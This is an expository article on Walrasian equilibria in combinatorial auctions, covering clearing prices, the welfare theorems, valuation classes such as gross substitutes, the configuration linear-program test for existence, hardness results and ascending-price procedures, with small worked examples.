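# Walrasian equilibria in combinatorial auctions: why item prices rarely clear the market and why the best allocation is hard to find

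## Items, bidders and clearing prices

A combinatorial auction is a sale of several different items in which bidders can bid on sets of items as well as single ones. Governments sell radio spectrum this way. Companies use the format in reverse to buy freight transport or materials, with suppliers as the bidders. The items are indivisible, so a bidder gets either all of an item or none of it.

The simplest way to run such a sale would be to put one price on each item and let every bidder buy whatever it likes best at those prices. With the right prices, no two bidders would want the same item and nothing of value would stay unsold. Economists call this a Walrasian equilibrium, after the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras, who described reaching it by trial and error, raising the price of whatever too many buyers want and lowering the price of whatever nobody wants. Roughgarden (2017)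 points out in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* that suitable prices exist under fairly mild assumptions when goods are divisible, like milk or wheat. They may not exist for indivisible goods such as houses or spectrum licences.

### Why bidders want bundles

Suppose an airline needs a take-off slot at one airport and a landing slot at another, and has no use for either alone. If the airports auction the slots separately, the airline has to bid on the first without knowing whether it will win the second, and it may end up paying for a slot it cannot use. Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg (2022), in *Combinatorial Auctions in Practice*, call this exposure risk. The seller cannot remove it by bundling the items in advance, because different bidders want different packages. Rassenti, Smith and Bulfin formally introduced combinatorial auctions in 1982 to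 allocate runway slots.

Some sellers had tried package bids long before. At a 1922 auction of 70 residence sites in Alameda, California, the winning bids on separate sites totalled $164,243.50, but after an appeal, a single bid of $350,000 for all of them won. Spectrum sales have since used the format, some with more items. *Pricing Valid Cuts for Price-Match Equilibria* (Day and Lubin, 2025) lists a British sale of 28 licences in 2013 and Canadian sales of 98 licences in 2014 and 318 in 2015.

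### Values, demands and welfare

An auction has m items and n bidders. A bundle is any set of items, including the empty set. Each bidder i has a valuation vᵢ, a function that gives the bidder's value vᵢ(S), in money, for each bundle S. The empty bundle is worth zero, and adding items never lowers a bundle's value, since bidders can throw away items they do not want. There are 2ᵐ − 1 non-empty bundles, so with 30 items, a full description of one bidder's valuation takes more than a billion numbers.

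In *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002) state two further assumptions that most of the literature makes tacitly. The first is that bidders measure everything in money, and the second is that each bidder cares only about its own bundle. The second assumption is restrictive in spectrum sales, where a phone company may care a lot about which rival wins the neighbouring licence.

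Let p(S) be the sum of the prices of the items in S. Bidder i's utility from buying S is its value for S minus the price of S, vᵢ(S) − p(S). A demanded bundle is one that maximizes this utility. Several bundles can tie, and the empty bundle is demanded whenever no purchase gives the bidder positive utility. The welfare of an allocation is the sum of the bidders' values for the bundles they receive. Payments don't affect welfare because the seller gains whatever the bidders pay.

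### Prices that clear the market

A Walrasian equilibrium consists of non-negative item prices and an allocation S₁, …, Sₙ of disjoint bundles to the bidders, such that

1. every bidder receives a demanded bundle: vᵢ(Sᵢ) − p(Sᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(T) − p(T) for every bidder i and every bundle T;
2. every unsold item has price zero.

The prices in such an equilibrium are clearing prices. Gul and Stacchetti (1999) give the definition in this form in *Walrasian Equilibrium with Gross Substitutes*. Under Condition 1, each bidder optimises alone, looking only at the price list. The resulting bundles must still not overlap.

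Take two items, a and b, and three bidders with unit-demand valuations, meaning that a bundle is worth as much as its single most valuable item. The bidders value a and b at (5, 3), (4, 4) and (2, 2). The best allocation gives a to bidder 1 and b to bidder 2, for a welfare of 5 + 4 = 9. Giving those two bidders the items the other way round yields only 7. Set both prices to 2:

| Bidder | Values of a, b | Utility from a | Utility from b | Utility from both | Utility from nothing | Receives |
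|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | a |
| 2 | 4, 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | b |
| 3 | 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | nothing |

Every bidder receives a demanded bundle and both items sell, so the market clears. But at a price of 2 for each item, bidder 2 would be just as happy with a, and bidder 3 is indifferent between buying one item and buying nothing. Someone still has to break these ties correctly to reach the best allocation. At prices of 3.50 for a and 2.50 for b, there are no ties, because each bidder demands only the bundle that the best allocation gives them.

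Clearing prices are usually not unique. In this example, they are all the prices that meet the following conditions. Bidder 3 stays out only if both prices are at least 2. Bidder 2 prefers b to a only if b costs no more than a, and buys it only if it costs at most 4. Bidder 1 prefers a to b only if a costs at most 2 more than b, and buys it only if it costs at most 5. The lowest clearing prices are 2 for each item. The highest are 5 for a and 4 for b, which give the seller the whole welfare of 9.

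The lowest clearing prices in this example are also the payments under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, which makes truthful bidding a bidder's best strategy. Under VCG, each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the others' total welfare. Without bidder 1, the other two could reach 4 + 2 = 6; with bidder 1 present, they get 4, so bidder 1 pays 2. By the same calculation, bidder 2 pays 7 − 5 = 2. With unit-demand bidders, the lowest clearing prices always equal the VCG payments, a result that Day and Lubin credit to Leonard (1983). With other bidders the two can differ, and work on clearing prices mostly sets incentives aside and assumes the bidders' true values are known.

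Without the second condition, high enough prices would satisfy the definition in any market, even though nothing would sell. Roughgarden notes this, as do Duguet, Harks and colleagues (2025) in a footnote to their own definition in *Minimal Regret Walrasian Equilibria for Combinatorial Markets*. If both items in the example are priced at 6, every bidder demands the empty bundle and receives it, so condition 1 holds, but welfare is 0 instead of 9. Condition 1 can also hold when only some items sell. At prices of 4.50 for a and 5 for b, bidder 1 buys a, nobody wants b, and welfare is only 5.

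Many spectrum sales open with a clock stage, in which the auctioneer announces item prices, each bidder names one bundle, and the auctioneer raises the price of every item that too many bidders named. According to Palacios-Huerta and colleagues, the stage ends once demand for every item is at or below supply. An item can therefore be left over at a positive price, in which case the final clock prices are not clearing prices.

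Some definitions, including Roughgarden's, instead require every item to be sold. This makes no difference if adding items to a bundle never lowers its value to a bidder. An unsold item has price zero, so the seller can give it to any bidder, who pays nothing more, loses no value, and still holds a demanded bundle.

### The two welfare theorems

Clearing prices keep bidders content, but they matter mainly because the allocation in a Walrasian equilibrium has the greatest welfare of all allocations. This result is the first welfare theorem.

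To prove it, let the prices p and the allocation S₁, …, Sₙ form an equilibrium, and let T₁, …, Tₙ be any other allocation. Since each bidder holds a demanded bundle,

vᵢ(Sᵢ) − p(Sᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Tᵢ) − p(Tᵢ) for every i.

Add these n inequalities and let P be the sum of all m item prices. On the left, the payments add up to exactly P, because any item missing from the bundles Sᵢ has price zero. On the right, they add up to at most P, because the bundles Tᵢ are disjoint. Hence

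Σ vᵢ(Sᵢ) ≥ Σ vᵢ(Tᵢ) + (P − Σ p(Tᵢ)) ≥ Σ vᵢ(Tᵢ),

and no allocation beats the equilibrium. The zero-price condition does its work in the step where the payments on the left add up to P.

The second welfare theorem is that clearing prices p support every welfare-maximising allocation, not just the original equilibrium allocation. Suppose T₁, …, Tₙ has the same welfare as the equilibrium allocation. Then the two ends of the last chain are equal, so every inequality in it holds with equality. The second becomes P = Σ p(Tᵢ), which means that every item left unsold under T has price zero. The first is a sum of n inequalities, each of which must also hold with equality, so each Tᵢ gives bidder i the same utility as Sᵢ and is also a demanded bundle. Therefore p and T form an equilibrium. Gul and Stacchetti prove this version as a lemma for their later arguments.

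Suppose bidder 1 in the example values the items at (5, 5) instead of (5, 3). Welfare is then 9 no matter which of the first two bidders gets which item. By the second theorem, any clearing prices must support both arrangements, so they must leave both bidders indifferent between the two items. The two prices must therefore be equal, and can be anything from 2 to 4.

Together, the theorems let us find a best allocation and clearing prices separately, because any best allocation goes with any clearing prices. The first theorem also implies that if no prices support one particular best allocation, then no clearing prices exist. Neither theorem guarantees that clearing prices exist.

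### From unit demand to general valuations

Whether clearing prices exist and how hard it is to find the best allocation both depend on the kind of valuations the bidders have. Researchers group valuations into nested classes. The first two classes in the table, unit-demand and additive valuations, do not contain each other, but every later class contains all the classes above it. From gross substitutes down, each example belongs to its own class and to none of the classes above it.

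| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-demand | A bundle is worth its most valuable item | a worth 5, b worth 3, both worth 5 |
| Additive | A bundle is worth the sum of its items | a worth 5, b worth 3, both worth 8 |
| Gross substitutes | Raising some prices never makes the bidder drop an item whose price did not change | Of three items, any one worth 5, any two 8, all three 9 |
| Submodular | An item adds no more value to a larger bundle than to a smaller one it contains | Items worth 2, 2 and 4, with the total capped at 4 |
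| XOS | The maximum of several additive valuations | Of three items, any one or two worth 2, all three 3 |
| Subadditive | Two bundles together are worth no more than the sum of their separate values | Of three items, any one worth 2, any two 3, all three 5 |
| General | Adding items never lowers the value | A steak and a bottle of wine worth 10 each alone and 40 together |

Lehmann and colleagues established the chain of valuation classes from gross substitutes to subadditive and showed that every inclusion is strict. Their last four examples in the table are worth examining closely.

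The capped valuation is budget-additive, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its item values, up to a fixed cap. It is submodular, because the cap can only shrink what a further item adds. Although it looks simple, it fails gross substitutes. When the items worth 2, 2 and 4 are priced at 0, 1 and 2, the bidder buys the first two for a utility of 3. If the first price rises to 2, the best purchase becomes the third item alone, for a utility of 2. The bidder drops the second item even though its price has not changed, which gross substitutes rules out.

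The XOS example is the maximum of four additive valuations: three that put 2 on one item and nothing on the others, and one that puts 1 on each. It is not submodular, since a second item adds nothing and a third adds 1. The subadditive example is not XOS, because some additive valuation in the list would have to total 5 over the three items. Its two highest-rated items would then total at least 10/3, but the bidder values any pair at only 3. The subadditive example also has a complementarity that appears only once the bidder owns an item. Each of the other two then adds 1 alone, but together they add 3. The steak and the wine are complements even when the bidder owns nothing, and so are the items in a single-minded bidder's bundle. Such a bidder wants one particular set of items and values only bundles that contain it.

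The steps of the chain differ greatly in size. A valuation can be treated as a point in a space with 2ᵐ − 1 dimensions, one for each non-empty bundle. Lehmann and colleagues proved that with three or more items, the gross substitutes valuations have zero volume in that space, while the submodular ones have positive volume. For any three items, gross substitutes requires at least one exact equation between the amounts that items add to one another, and almost any small change in the numbers breaks it. Submodularity requires only inequalities, which can have slack. Gross substitutes can still occur in practice, because bidders do not draw their values at random from this space. For example, a buyer who needs exactly one house satisfies the equations automatically.

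Gross substitutes began as a condition on labour markets. In *Job Matching, Coalition Formation, and Gross Substitutes*, Kelso and Crawford (1982) studied firms competing for workers and showed that an equilibrium exists if each firm treats all workers as gross substitutes. In *Gross Substitutability*, Paes Leme restates their argument with buyers in place of firms, items in place of workers and prices in place of salaries. The procedure is then Walras's trial and error, except that prices only rise. Koopmans and Beckmann had earlier solved the unit-demand case as an assignment problem. Gul and Stacchetti later proved a converse, that gross substitutes is the largest class of valuations that contains the unit-demand valuations and guarantees clearing prices.

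### Asking bidders about their values

Nobody can write down a billion numbers, so an auctioneer has to learn about valuations by asking questions. *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I* (Blumrosen and Nisan, 2005) compares several kinds of question. The two most important are value queries and demand queries. In a value query, the auctioneer names a bundle and the bidder replies with its value. In a demand query, the auctioneer names a price for each item and the bidder replies with a demanded bundle. In the three-bidder market, bidder 1 answers 5 to a value query about both items together, and answers *a* to a demand query with each item priced at 2.

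Demand queries are more powerful than value queries. To learn how much an item j adds to a bundle A, the auctioneer can price the items of A at zero, price everything else except j too high for the bidder to buy, and vary the price of j. The bidder takes j when its price is below the amount it adds and leaves it when the price is above. If values are whole numbers of t binary digits, binary search finds this amount in about t queries. Building up a bundle one item at a time then gives its full value after roughly m × t demand queries. Blumrosen and Nisan proved that imitating a single demand query, however, can take exponentially many value queries. For gross substitutes valuations the difference mostly disappears, because a modest number of value queries is enough to imitate a demand query.

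The choice between value and demand queries affects how to interpret any result about what an auction can achieve. Demand queries are natural for a person looking at a price list, but a bidder whose valuation is stored in a computer program may have to solve a hard optimisation problem to answer one. To answer a value query, the bidder only has to report one number.

### Two questions about a market

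For a given set of bidders and items, we can ask whether clearing prices exist and whether anyone can find the best allocation with a reasonable amount of communication and computing. The questions are related because, by the first welfare theorem, every equilibrium allocation is a best allocation. However, some markets have no clearing prices, even though every market has a best allocation.

Babichenko, Dobzinski and Nisan (2018) write in *The Communication Complexity of Local Search* that Walrasian equilibria "only rarely exist" and that maximising welfare is "usually infeasible", in particular because it can take an amount of communication exponential in the number of items. Feldman, Gravin and Lucier (2013) likewise write in *Combinatorial Walrasian Equilibrium* that the equilibrium exists "only in very restrictive cases". Both remarks introduce work on weaker goals, and neither is based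 on a count of actual markets. They are fair as statements about guarantees, because outside gross substitutes, few classes of valuations guarantee that every market drawn from them will clear.

With only one bidder, prices of zero clear the market whatever the valuation, because the bidder takes everything. In general, whether clearing prices exist depends on all the bidders together, so a test for them must take the whole market into account. Bikhchandani and Mamer found such a test in 1997, using the configuration linear program, a version of the welfare problem in which bidders may receive fractions of bundles.

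## Testing whether a given market has clearing prices

The test in *Competitive Equilibrium in an Exchange Economy with Indivisibilities* (Bikhchandani and Mamer, 1997) compares the maximum total welfare when bidders must receive whole bundles to the maximum when they can receive fractions of bundles. Clearing prices exist exactly when the two are equal.

### The configuration linear program

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression under linear constraints. The configuration linear program has one variable xᵢ(S) for each bidder i and bundle S, which stands for the fraction of S that bidder i receives:

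maximise Σᵢ Σ_S vᵢ(S) xᵢ(S), subject to

- Σ_S xᵢ(S) = 1 for every bidder i;
- Σᵢ Σ_{S containing j} xᵢ(S) ≤ 1 for every item j;
- xᵢ(S) ≥ 0 for every i and S.

The first line of constraints gives each bidder one bundle in total, counting the empty bundle. The second limits the allocation to one unit of each item. If every variable is 0 or 1, the solution is an ordinary allocation and the objective is its welfare. Allowing fractions only adds options, so the best fractional welfare is never below the best whole-bundle welfare. The difference between them is the integrality gap. Many works instead define the gap as a ratio, so a gap of 1 means no difference. *Combinatorial Auctions with Endowment Effect* (2018) states the test using this ratio.

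The fractions are easier to understand as probabilities, as Feige (2024) treats them in his lecture notes *Combinatorial auctions and the configuration LP*. Each bidder draws a random bundle, and the constraints ensure that the bidders together draw each item at most once on average. Two bidders may still draw the same item, so a fractional solution may not correspond to any allocation an auctioneer could carry out.

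### Prices from the dual program

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program whose feasible solutions all give bounds on the first. For the configuration program the dual is:

minimise Σᵢ uᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ, subject to

- uᵢ + p(S) ≥ vᵢ(S) for every bidder i and bundle S;
- pⱼ ≥ 0 for every item j.

The variable pⱼ is a price for item j, and uᵢ is a utility for bidder i. Moving p(S) to the other side turns the main constraint into uᵢ ≥ vᵢ(S) − p(S), so uᵢ must be at least the utility that bidder i could get from any bundle at these prices. Since the program minimises, it sets uᵢ equal to the utility of a demanded bundle. The dual is therefore a search over price lists for the lowest value of

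f(p) = Σᵢ max_S [vᵢ(S) − p(S)] + P,

where P is again the sum of all item prices. This is what the bidders and the seller would have between them if every bidder got a demanded bundle and the seller was paid for every item. At most price lists, no allocation can deliver that much.

The best welfare in the earlier market with three unit-demand bidders is 9, and f falls to 9 only at clearing prices. Prices of 2 for each item clear the market and give utilities of 3, 2 and 0, so f = 5 + 4 = 9. At 6 for each item, nobody wants anything and f = 12. At 4.50 for a and 5 for b, b stays unsold and f = 0.50 + 9.50 = 10.

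### Why the test works

Take any solution x of the configuration program and any u and p that satisfy the dual constraints. Let qⱼ be the total fraction of item j that the bidders receive under x. Replacing each vᵢ(S) with uᵢ + p(S), which is at least as large, gives

Σᵢ Σ_S vᵢ(S) xᵢ(S) ≤ Σᵢ Σ_S (uᵢ + p(S)) xᵢ(S) = Σᵢ uᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼqⱼ ≤ Σᵢ uᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ.

So no fractional allocation has more welfare than the dual objective. The two ends of the chain are equal exactly when both of these conditions hold:

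- if xᵢ(S) > 0, then uᵢ = vᵢ(S) − p(S), which makes S a demanded bundle for bidder i;
- if pⱼ > 0, then qⱼ = 1, which means that item j sells completely.

These are the complementary slackness conditions. When x uses only whole bundles, they are the two conditions that define a Walrasian equilibrium.

Now suppose the market has an equilibrium, and set each uᵢ to bidder i's utility in it. Both conditions hold, so the equilibrium allocation's welfare equals the dual objective. No fractional allocation can have higher welfare, so this whole-bundle allocation is an optimal solution of the configuration program.

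Conversely, suppose some optimal solution uses only whole bundles, and take any optimal solution of the dual. Their values are equal by the strong duality theorem of linear programming, so both conditions hold and the dual prices clear the market.

The proof also strengthens the first welfare theorem by showing that an equilibrium allocation has at least as much welfare as every other allocation, fractional or ordinary. When an equilibrium exists, the clearing prices are exactly the price lists that minimise f (Paes Leme and Wong, 2015, *Computing Walrasian Equilibria*). When no equilibrium exists, f still has a minimum, but the prices there do not clear the market.

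### Two items and no clearing prices

The standard example of a market without clearing prices has only two items and two bidders. Bidder A would pay 3 for both items together and nothing for one alone. Bidder B wants only one item and would pay 2 for either.

The best allocation gives both items to A, for a welfare of 3, so by the first welfare theorem any equilibrium must do the same. B is content with nothing only if each item costs at least 2, so the two prices must sum to at least 4. But A buys the pair only if the prices sum to at most 3, so no prices clear the market.

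The linear program shows the same failure without using the first welfare theorem. Suppose A gets half of the pair, and B gets half of item a and half of item b. Each item is fully used, and welfare is 3/2 + 2/2 + 2/2 = 3.5. No fractional allocation does better, because at prices of 1.50 for each item, A's best utility is 0, B's is 0.50, and f = 0.50 + 3 = 3.5. Allocating whole bundles gives welfare of at most 3, so the market has no clearing prices.

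If the seller posts those prices of 1.50 anyway, A is indifferent between buying the pair and buying nothing, and B wants one item. If A buys the pair, B cannot get the item it wants. If B buys an item, the other stays unsold at a positive price.

Clearing prices exist if A's value for the pair is high enough. Suppose A values the pair at t, where 0 < t < 4. The same split is worth t/2 + 2, which is more than either the t from giving A the pair or the 2 from giving B an item. Prices of t/2 for each item show that the split is optimal, so the market still has no clearing prices. At t = 4, the split is worth no more than giving A the pair, and prices of 2 for each item clear the market.

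Jagadeesan and Teytelboym (2025), in *The Economics of Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods*, credit this type of counterexample to Henry in 1970 and to Kelso and Crawford. They argue that no clearing prices exist because the items are complements for one bidder and substitutes for the other.

### Three bidders who each want a pair

A market can also lack clearing prices when every bidder treats the items only as complements. This takes at least three items because, as Jagadeesan and Teytelboym note, complements have the same mathematical form as substitutes when there are only two. They credit Bikhchandani and Mamer with showing that it can happen with three.

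Let the items be a, b and c. One single-minded bidder wants a and b, another wants b and c, and a third wants a and c, each at a value of 1. Any two of these pairs share an item, so only one bidder can win and the best welfare is 1. If fractional allocations are allowed, each bidder can have half of its pair. Each item belongs to two pairs, so this split uses up every item and yields 1.5. Prices of 0.50 per item leave every bidder with a utility of 0 and give f = 1.5, so the split is optimal. Since 1.5 is greater than 1, the market has no clearing prices.

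A direct argument also shows that no item prices clear this market. Suppose the bidder who wants a and b wins. Item c then adds no value to any bidder's bundle, so its price must be zero. Items a and b must therefore each cost at least 1 to keep the other two bidders from buying, but the winner will pay at most 1 for both. The same reasoning applies whichever bidder wins.

Duguet and colleagues interpret the gap of 0.5 in this market as the smallest total regret possible under item prices when unsold items are priced at zero. A bidder's regret is the utility they miss by not receiving a bundle they demand at those prices.

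### Running the test

For a market with known bidders, the test has four steps:

1. Solve the dual. This gives the best fractional welfare and a list of prices.
2. Find the best welfare with whole bundles, and an allocation that reaches it.
3. Compare the two numbers. If the whole-bundle welfare is lower, the market has no clearing prices.
4. If the numbers are equal, the prices from step 1 clear the market, together with the allocation from step 2.

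The dual has only m + n variables, but it has a constraint for every pair of bidder and bundle, so ten bidders and 30 items produce more than ten billion constraints. The ellipsoid method can solve the dual without listing them all. It only needs a way to check whether a trial solution satisfies every constraint and, if not, to find one that it violates.

A demand query to each bidder at the trial prices checks whether the trial solution satisfies every constraint. Bidder i replies with a bundle S that maximizes its utility, vᵢ(S) − p(S). If that utility exceeds the trial value of uᵢ, the constraint for i and S fails. If no bidder's reply violates its constraint, every constraint holds, because no other bundle would give any bidder a higher utility. In the two-item market, suppose each item has a trial price of 1 and each bidder has a trial utility of 0. Bidder A replies with the pair, which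 gives it a utility of 1, so the trial solution violates the constraint for A and the pair.

The method keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in m + n dimensions, that is certain to contain an optimal solution, and tests its centre. If the centre breaks a constraint, the method discards one side of the ellipsoid. If it breaks none, the method discards the side where the objective is higher. It then encloses what remains in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats. The volume shrinks by a predictable factor each time, so the number of steps grows only polynomially in m, n and the number of digits in the values. The method only approximates the optimum, but when the values are whole numbers, the corners of the set of clearing prices have coordinates that are fractions with denominators of at most mᵐ. A close enough approximation can therefore be rounded to an exact answer.

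Paes Leme and Wong, who credit the demand-query approach to Nisan and Segal, showed that clearing prices can be found with even less information. To lower f, it is enough to know how many bidders want each item at the current prices, because f falls when the price of an item with too many takers rises a little. Walras's trial and error adjusts prices in the same way. Their algorithm uses only total demand, not individual bidders' demands. If clearing prices exist, it finds them with a number of queries that grows roughly as m² and hardly depends on the number of bidders. The algorithm does not replace the test, because total demand carries no information about welfare, and ties can make it unclear whether a price list clears the market even when the algorithm has found the right one.

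The auctioneer can also get the fractional allocation from step 1 by keeping only the variables xᵢ(S) whose constraints came up during the search and solving the much smaller program that remains. If the solution uses only whole bundles, the market has clearing prices and the test is over. A solution with fractions is inconclusive, because a whole-bundle solution may be equally good. For instance, suppose one unit-demand bidder values each of two items at 5 and another values each at 4. Giving both bidders half of each item yields a total value of 9, and so does giving each bidder one whole item.

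Step 2 takes the most computation, since finding the best whole-bundle welfare is NP-hard in general. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. "Fast" means that the time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. NP-hardness describes the worst case as markets grow. Day and Lubin assume auctions small enough for commercial optimisation software to solve comfortably, and argue that many real ones are. Their largest example, the Canadian sale of 318 licences, grouped the licences into 106 types and used a specialised bidding language to keep the problem manageable.

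Step 2 is not needed as a check if the bidders' valuations belong to a class that guarantees clearing prices. The two numbers must then be equal, so the dual already gives the best welfare. *Why Prices Need Algorithms* (Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2015) builds on this connection.

### Starting from the best allocation

An auctioneer who already has a best allocation doesn't need to solve the dual. In *Walrasian Equilibria in Markets with Small Demands* (2020), Deligkas, Melissourgos and Spirakis split the problem into finding a best allocation and then looking for prices that support it. By the second welfare theorem, any best allocation will do.

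Finding clearing prices means solving a system of linear inequalities. Chen and Rudra show in *Walrasian Equilibrium* (2005) that this system is especially small when bidders are single-minded. Each winner's bundle must cost at most what the winner would pay for it, the bundle each loser wanted must cost at least what the loser would pay, and unsold items must be free. That makes one inequality for each bidder, plus the conditions on individual prices. The seller can also find the clearing prices that raise the most revenue by choosing the solution with the highest total price.

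For bidders who get value from at most k items, the system has at most n inequalities for each bundle of up to k items, so its size is polynomial for fixed k. Nearly all of the difficulty for these bidders, too, is therefore in finding the allocation.

### Deciding existence is hard

Chen, Deng and Sun showed in 2004 that deciding whether clearing prices exist, without having to find the best allocation, is NP-hard even for single-minded bidders. The problem is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and that a "yes" can be confirmed quickly. Given the prices and the allocation, anyone can check the inequalities above.

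To see why, we can combine the three-pairs market with an NP-complete problem called exact cover by 3-sets. Given k elements and a list of three-element sets, the problem is to decide whether some of the sets together contain every element exactly once.

Each element e becomes three items: e itself and two extras, e′ and e″. Each set on the list gets a single-minded bidder who wants its three elements and pays 3 for them. Each element also gets three bidders who want the pairs {e, e′}, {e′, e″} and {e, e″} and pay 2 for a pair.

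If every item costs 1, each bidder's bundle costs exactly what the bidder would pay, so all utilities are 0 and f = 3k. Giving every pair bidder a half share of its pair also yields 3k, so the best fractional welfare is 3k whatever sets are on the list. An allocation of whole bundles reaches 3k only if the winning bundles contain each of the 3k items exactly once. If the bidder for {e, e′} wins, nobody can use e″, because both pairs that contain it overlap with {e, e′}. Similarly, nobody can use e′ if the bidder for {e, e″} wins. The bidder for {e′, e″} must therefore win for every element e, and the bidders for the listed sets must cover the elements themselves. By the Bikhchandani-Mamer test, the market has clearing prices exactly when the list contains an exact cover.

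Step 1 takes no work in this market, because prices of 1 for every item are an optimal dual solution. These prices clear the market if any prices do. The hard part is deciding whether there is a set of bidders whose bundles together contain every item exactly once.

Deciding whether clearing prices exist can be hard without complements. Deligkas and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard even for submodular bidders who get value from at most two items, and for budget-additive bidders who get value from at most three. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for single-minded bidders who want at most two items each. The three-pairs market is in this class. Each pair is a link between two items, so finding the best allocation means choosing the most valuable set of links that do not share an item, a matching problem with well-known fast algorithms.

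### Paths in a tree

Chen and Rudra found another easy class by restricting how the bundles overlap. In their tollbooth problem, the items are the road segments of a network, and each bidder wants all the segments along one path. If the network is a tree, meaning it has no loops, an algorithm can find a best allocation in polynomial time and then solve the inequalities for the prices.

The algorithm picks a node as the root and works towards it from the outer ends of the tree. At most one path can win each segment, so the algorithm tries every path that could win it, as well as the option that none does. A path that enters a node from above can continue into at most one of the branches below. Once that path is fixed, the algorithm can treat the other branches separately and reuse the best results already computed for them. If no node has more than two branches below it, the running time grows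 as m × n². With more branches, the algorithm also has to solve a matching problem at each node, because a winning path may join any two of them.

A market on a tree can be tested quickly, but it may not have clearing prices. For example, three roads that meet at a junction form a tree, and if each of three bidders wants to travel between a different pair of outer ends, the result is the three-pairs market, which has no clearing prices. Clearing prices always exist if all the segments lie on a single line. Chen and Rudra proved that computing an equilibrium on networks with loops is NP-hard even when one exists, but they left open how hard it is to decide whether one exists.

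The Bikhchandani-Mamer test is exact, but it works on one market at a time. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym point out that its condition is a property of linear and integer programs, so it does not explain in economic terms which preferences let a market clear. A seller who has to choose the auction rules before knowing who will bid needs a condition, such as gross substitutes, that each bidder's valuation can meet on its own.

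## Gross substitutes: when raising prices clears the market

Suppose a bidder demands bundle S at prices p, and then some prices rise and none fall, giving new prices q. The bidder's valuation satisfies gross substitutes if, for every such p, S and q, the bidder demands some bundle at q that contains every item of S whose price did not change.

The definition requires only one such bundle because of ties. Suppose a bidder wants a single item and likes a and b equally at current prices. If the price of a third item goes up, the bidder may happen to switch from a to b. This does not count as dropping a, since buying a is still one of its best options.

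Kelso and Crawford's proof that clearing prices exist whenever every bidder's valuation satisfies gross substitutes also shows how to find them.

### Raising prices step by step

In the original procedure, as Gul and Stacchetti (2000) point out in *The English Auction with Differentiated Commodities*, money comes in small fixed units and the rules restrict which bids a buyer can make. Paes Leme gives a simpler version:

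1. Choose a price increment δ > 0, set every price to zero and give all the items to bidder 1.
2. Find a bidder whose bundle is not a demanded bundle at the prices that bidder faces. Items it already holds cost it the current price, and items that others hold cost it δ more.
3. Let that bidder choose a demanded bundle at those prices that includes everything it already holds. It takes the extra items from whoever has them, and the price of each item taken rises by δ.
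4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every bidder holds a demanded bundle at the prices it faces.

The procedure must end, because prices never fall and nobody takes an item that costs more than the highest value any bidder has for any bundle.

In the three-bidder market from the opening section, the bidders want one item each and value a and b at (5, 3), (4, 4) and (2, 2). Bidder 1 starts with both items and has no reason to move. With an increment of 1, the procedure takes three turns:

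| Turn | Bidder | Cost of a, b to that bidder | Utility from a, b | Takes | Prices of a, b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | b from bidder 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 0 | a from bidder 1 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | a from bidder 3 | 2, 1 |

Bidder 3 would now have to pay 3 for a or 2 for b, and neither would leave it better off than buying nothing. The other two bidders are also content, so the procedure stops with the best allocation, worth 9. The final prices are slightly too low to clear the market, since bidder 3 would buy b at the listed price of 1 if it didn't have to pay the increment as well. With an increment of 0.50 and the same tie-breaking, the prices end at 2 and 1.50. As the increment shrinks, they approach the lowest clearing prices, which are 2 for each item.

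### Why the proof needs gross substitutes

Step 3 assumes that the bidder can find a demanded bundle that includes everything it already holds. Gross substitutes guarantees this. When a bidder takes an item, it pays the higher price it was already facing, so its own move does not change the prices it faces. After that, its prices change only when other bidders take items, which raises the prices of those items. The items it still holds cost the same as before, so by the definition of gross substitutes, some demanded bundle still contains all of them.

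As a result, no bidder ever puts an item back. Bidder 1 holds everything at the start, so every item has a holder throughout, and the procedure cannot end with an unsold item at a positive price.

The earlier market with two items and no clearing prices shows how the procedure can fail without gross substitutes. Bidder A would pay 3 for the pair and nothing for one item alone, while bidder B would pay 2 for either item. Suppose prices rise in steps of 0.50 and A buys whenever it is indifferent. The bidders take the items from each other until A holds only a, at a price of 2, and would have to pay another 2 to get b back. The pair is worth only 3 to A, so A drops a. B already has b and doesn't want a second item, so a goes unsold at a price of 2. The final welfare is 2, although the best allocation is worth 3.

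### From small increments to exact prices

When the procedure stops, each bidder i holds a bundle Sᵢ such that, for every other bundle T,

vᵢ(Sᵢ) − p(Sᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(T) − p(T) − δ·|T \ Sᵢ|,

where |T \ Sᵢ| is the number of items in T that bidder i does not hold. This is the first condition of a Walrasian equilibrium, except that each bidder may miss out on up to δ of utility per item.

Every item has a holder, so adding up these inequalities as in the proof of the first welfare theorem shows that the final welfare is within δm of the best possible. If all values are whole numbers and δ is below 1/m, the shortfall is a whole number smaller than 1, so it is zero and the allocation is optimal.

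Proving that exact clearing prices exist takes one more step. If we run the procedure with increments δ = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, some allocation occurs infinitely often, because there are only finitely many. The price lists that accompany it are bounded, so a subsequence of them converges. In the limit, the term with δ vanishes, so every bidder holds a demanded bundle. Every item still has a holder, so the limiting prices clear the market.

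### Three ways to check a valuation

The definition covers infinitely many pairs of price lists, which makes it hard to check directly. Several equivalent conditions are easier to use.

A valuation has the **single improvement** property if, whenever a bundle is not demanded, the bidder can increase its utility by adding an item, dropping an item or swapping one item for another. Gul and Stacchetti proved in 1999 that this property is equivalent to gross substitutes when extra items never reduce a bundle's value. A bidder can then find a demanded bundle by starting with any bundle and making these changes one at a time until none of them helps.

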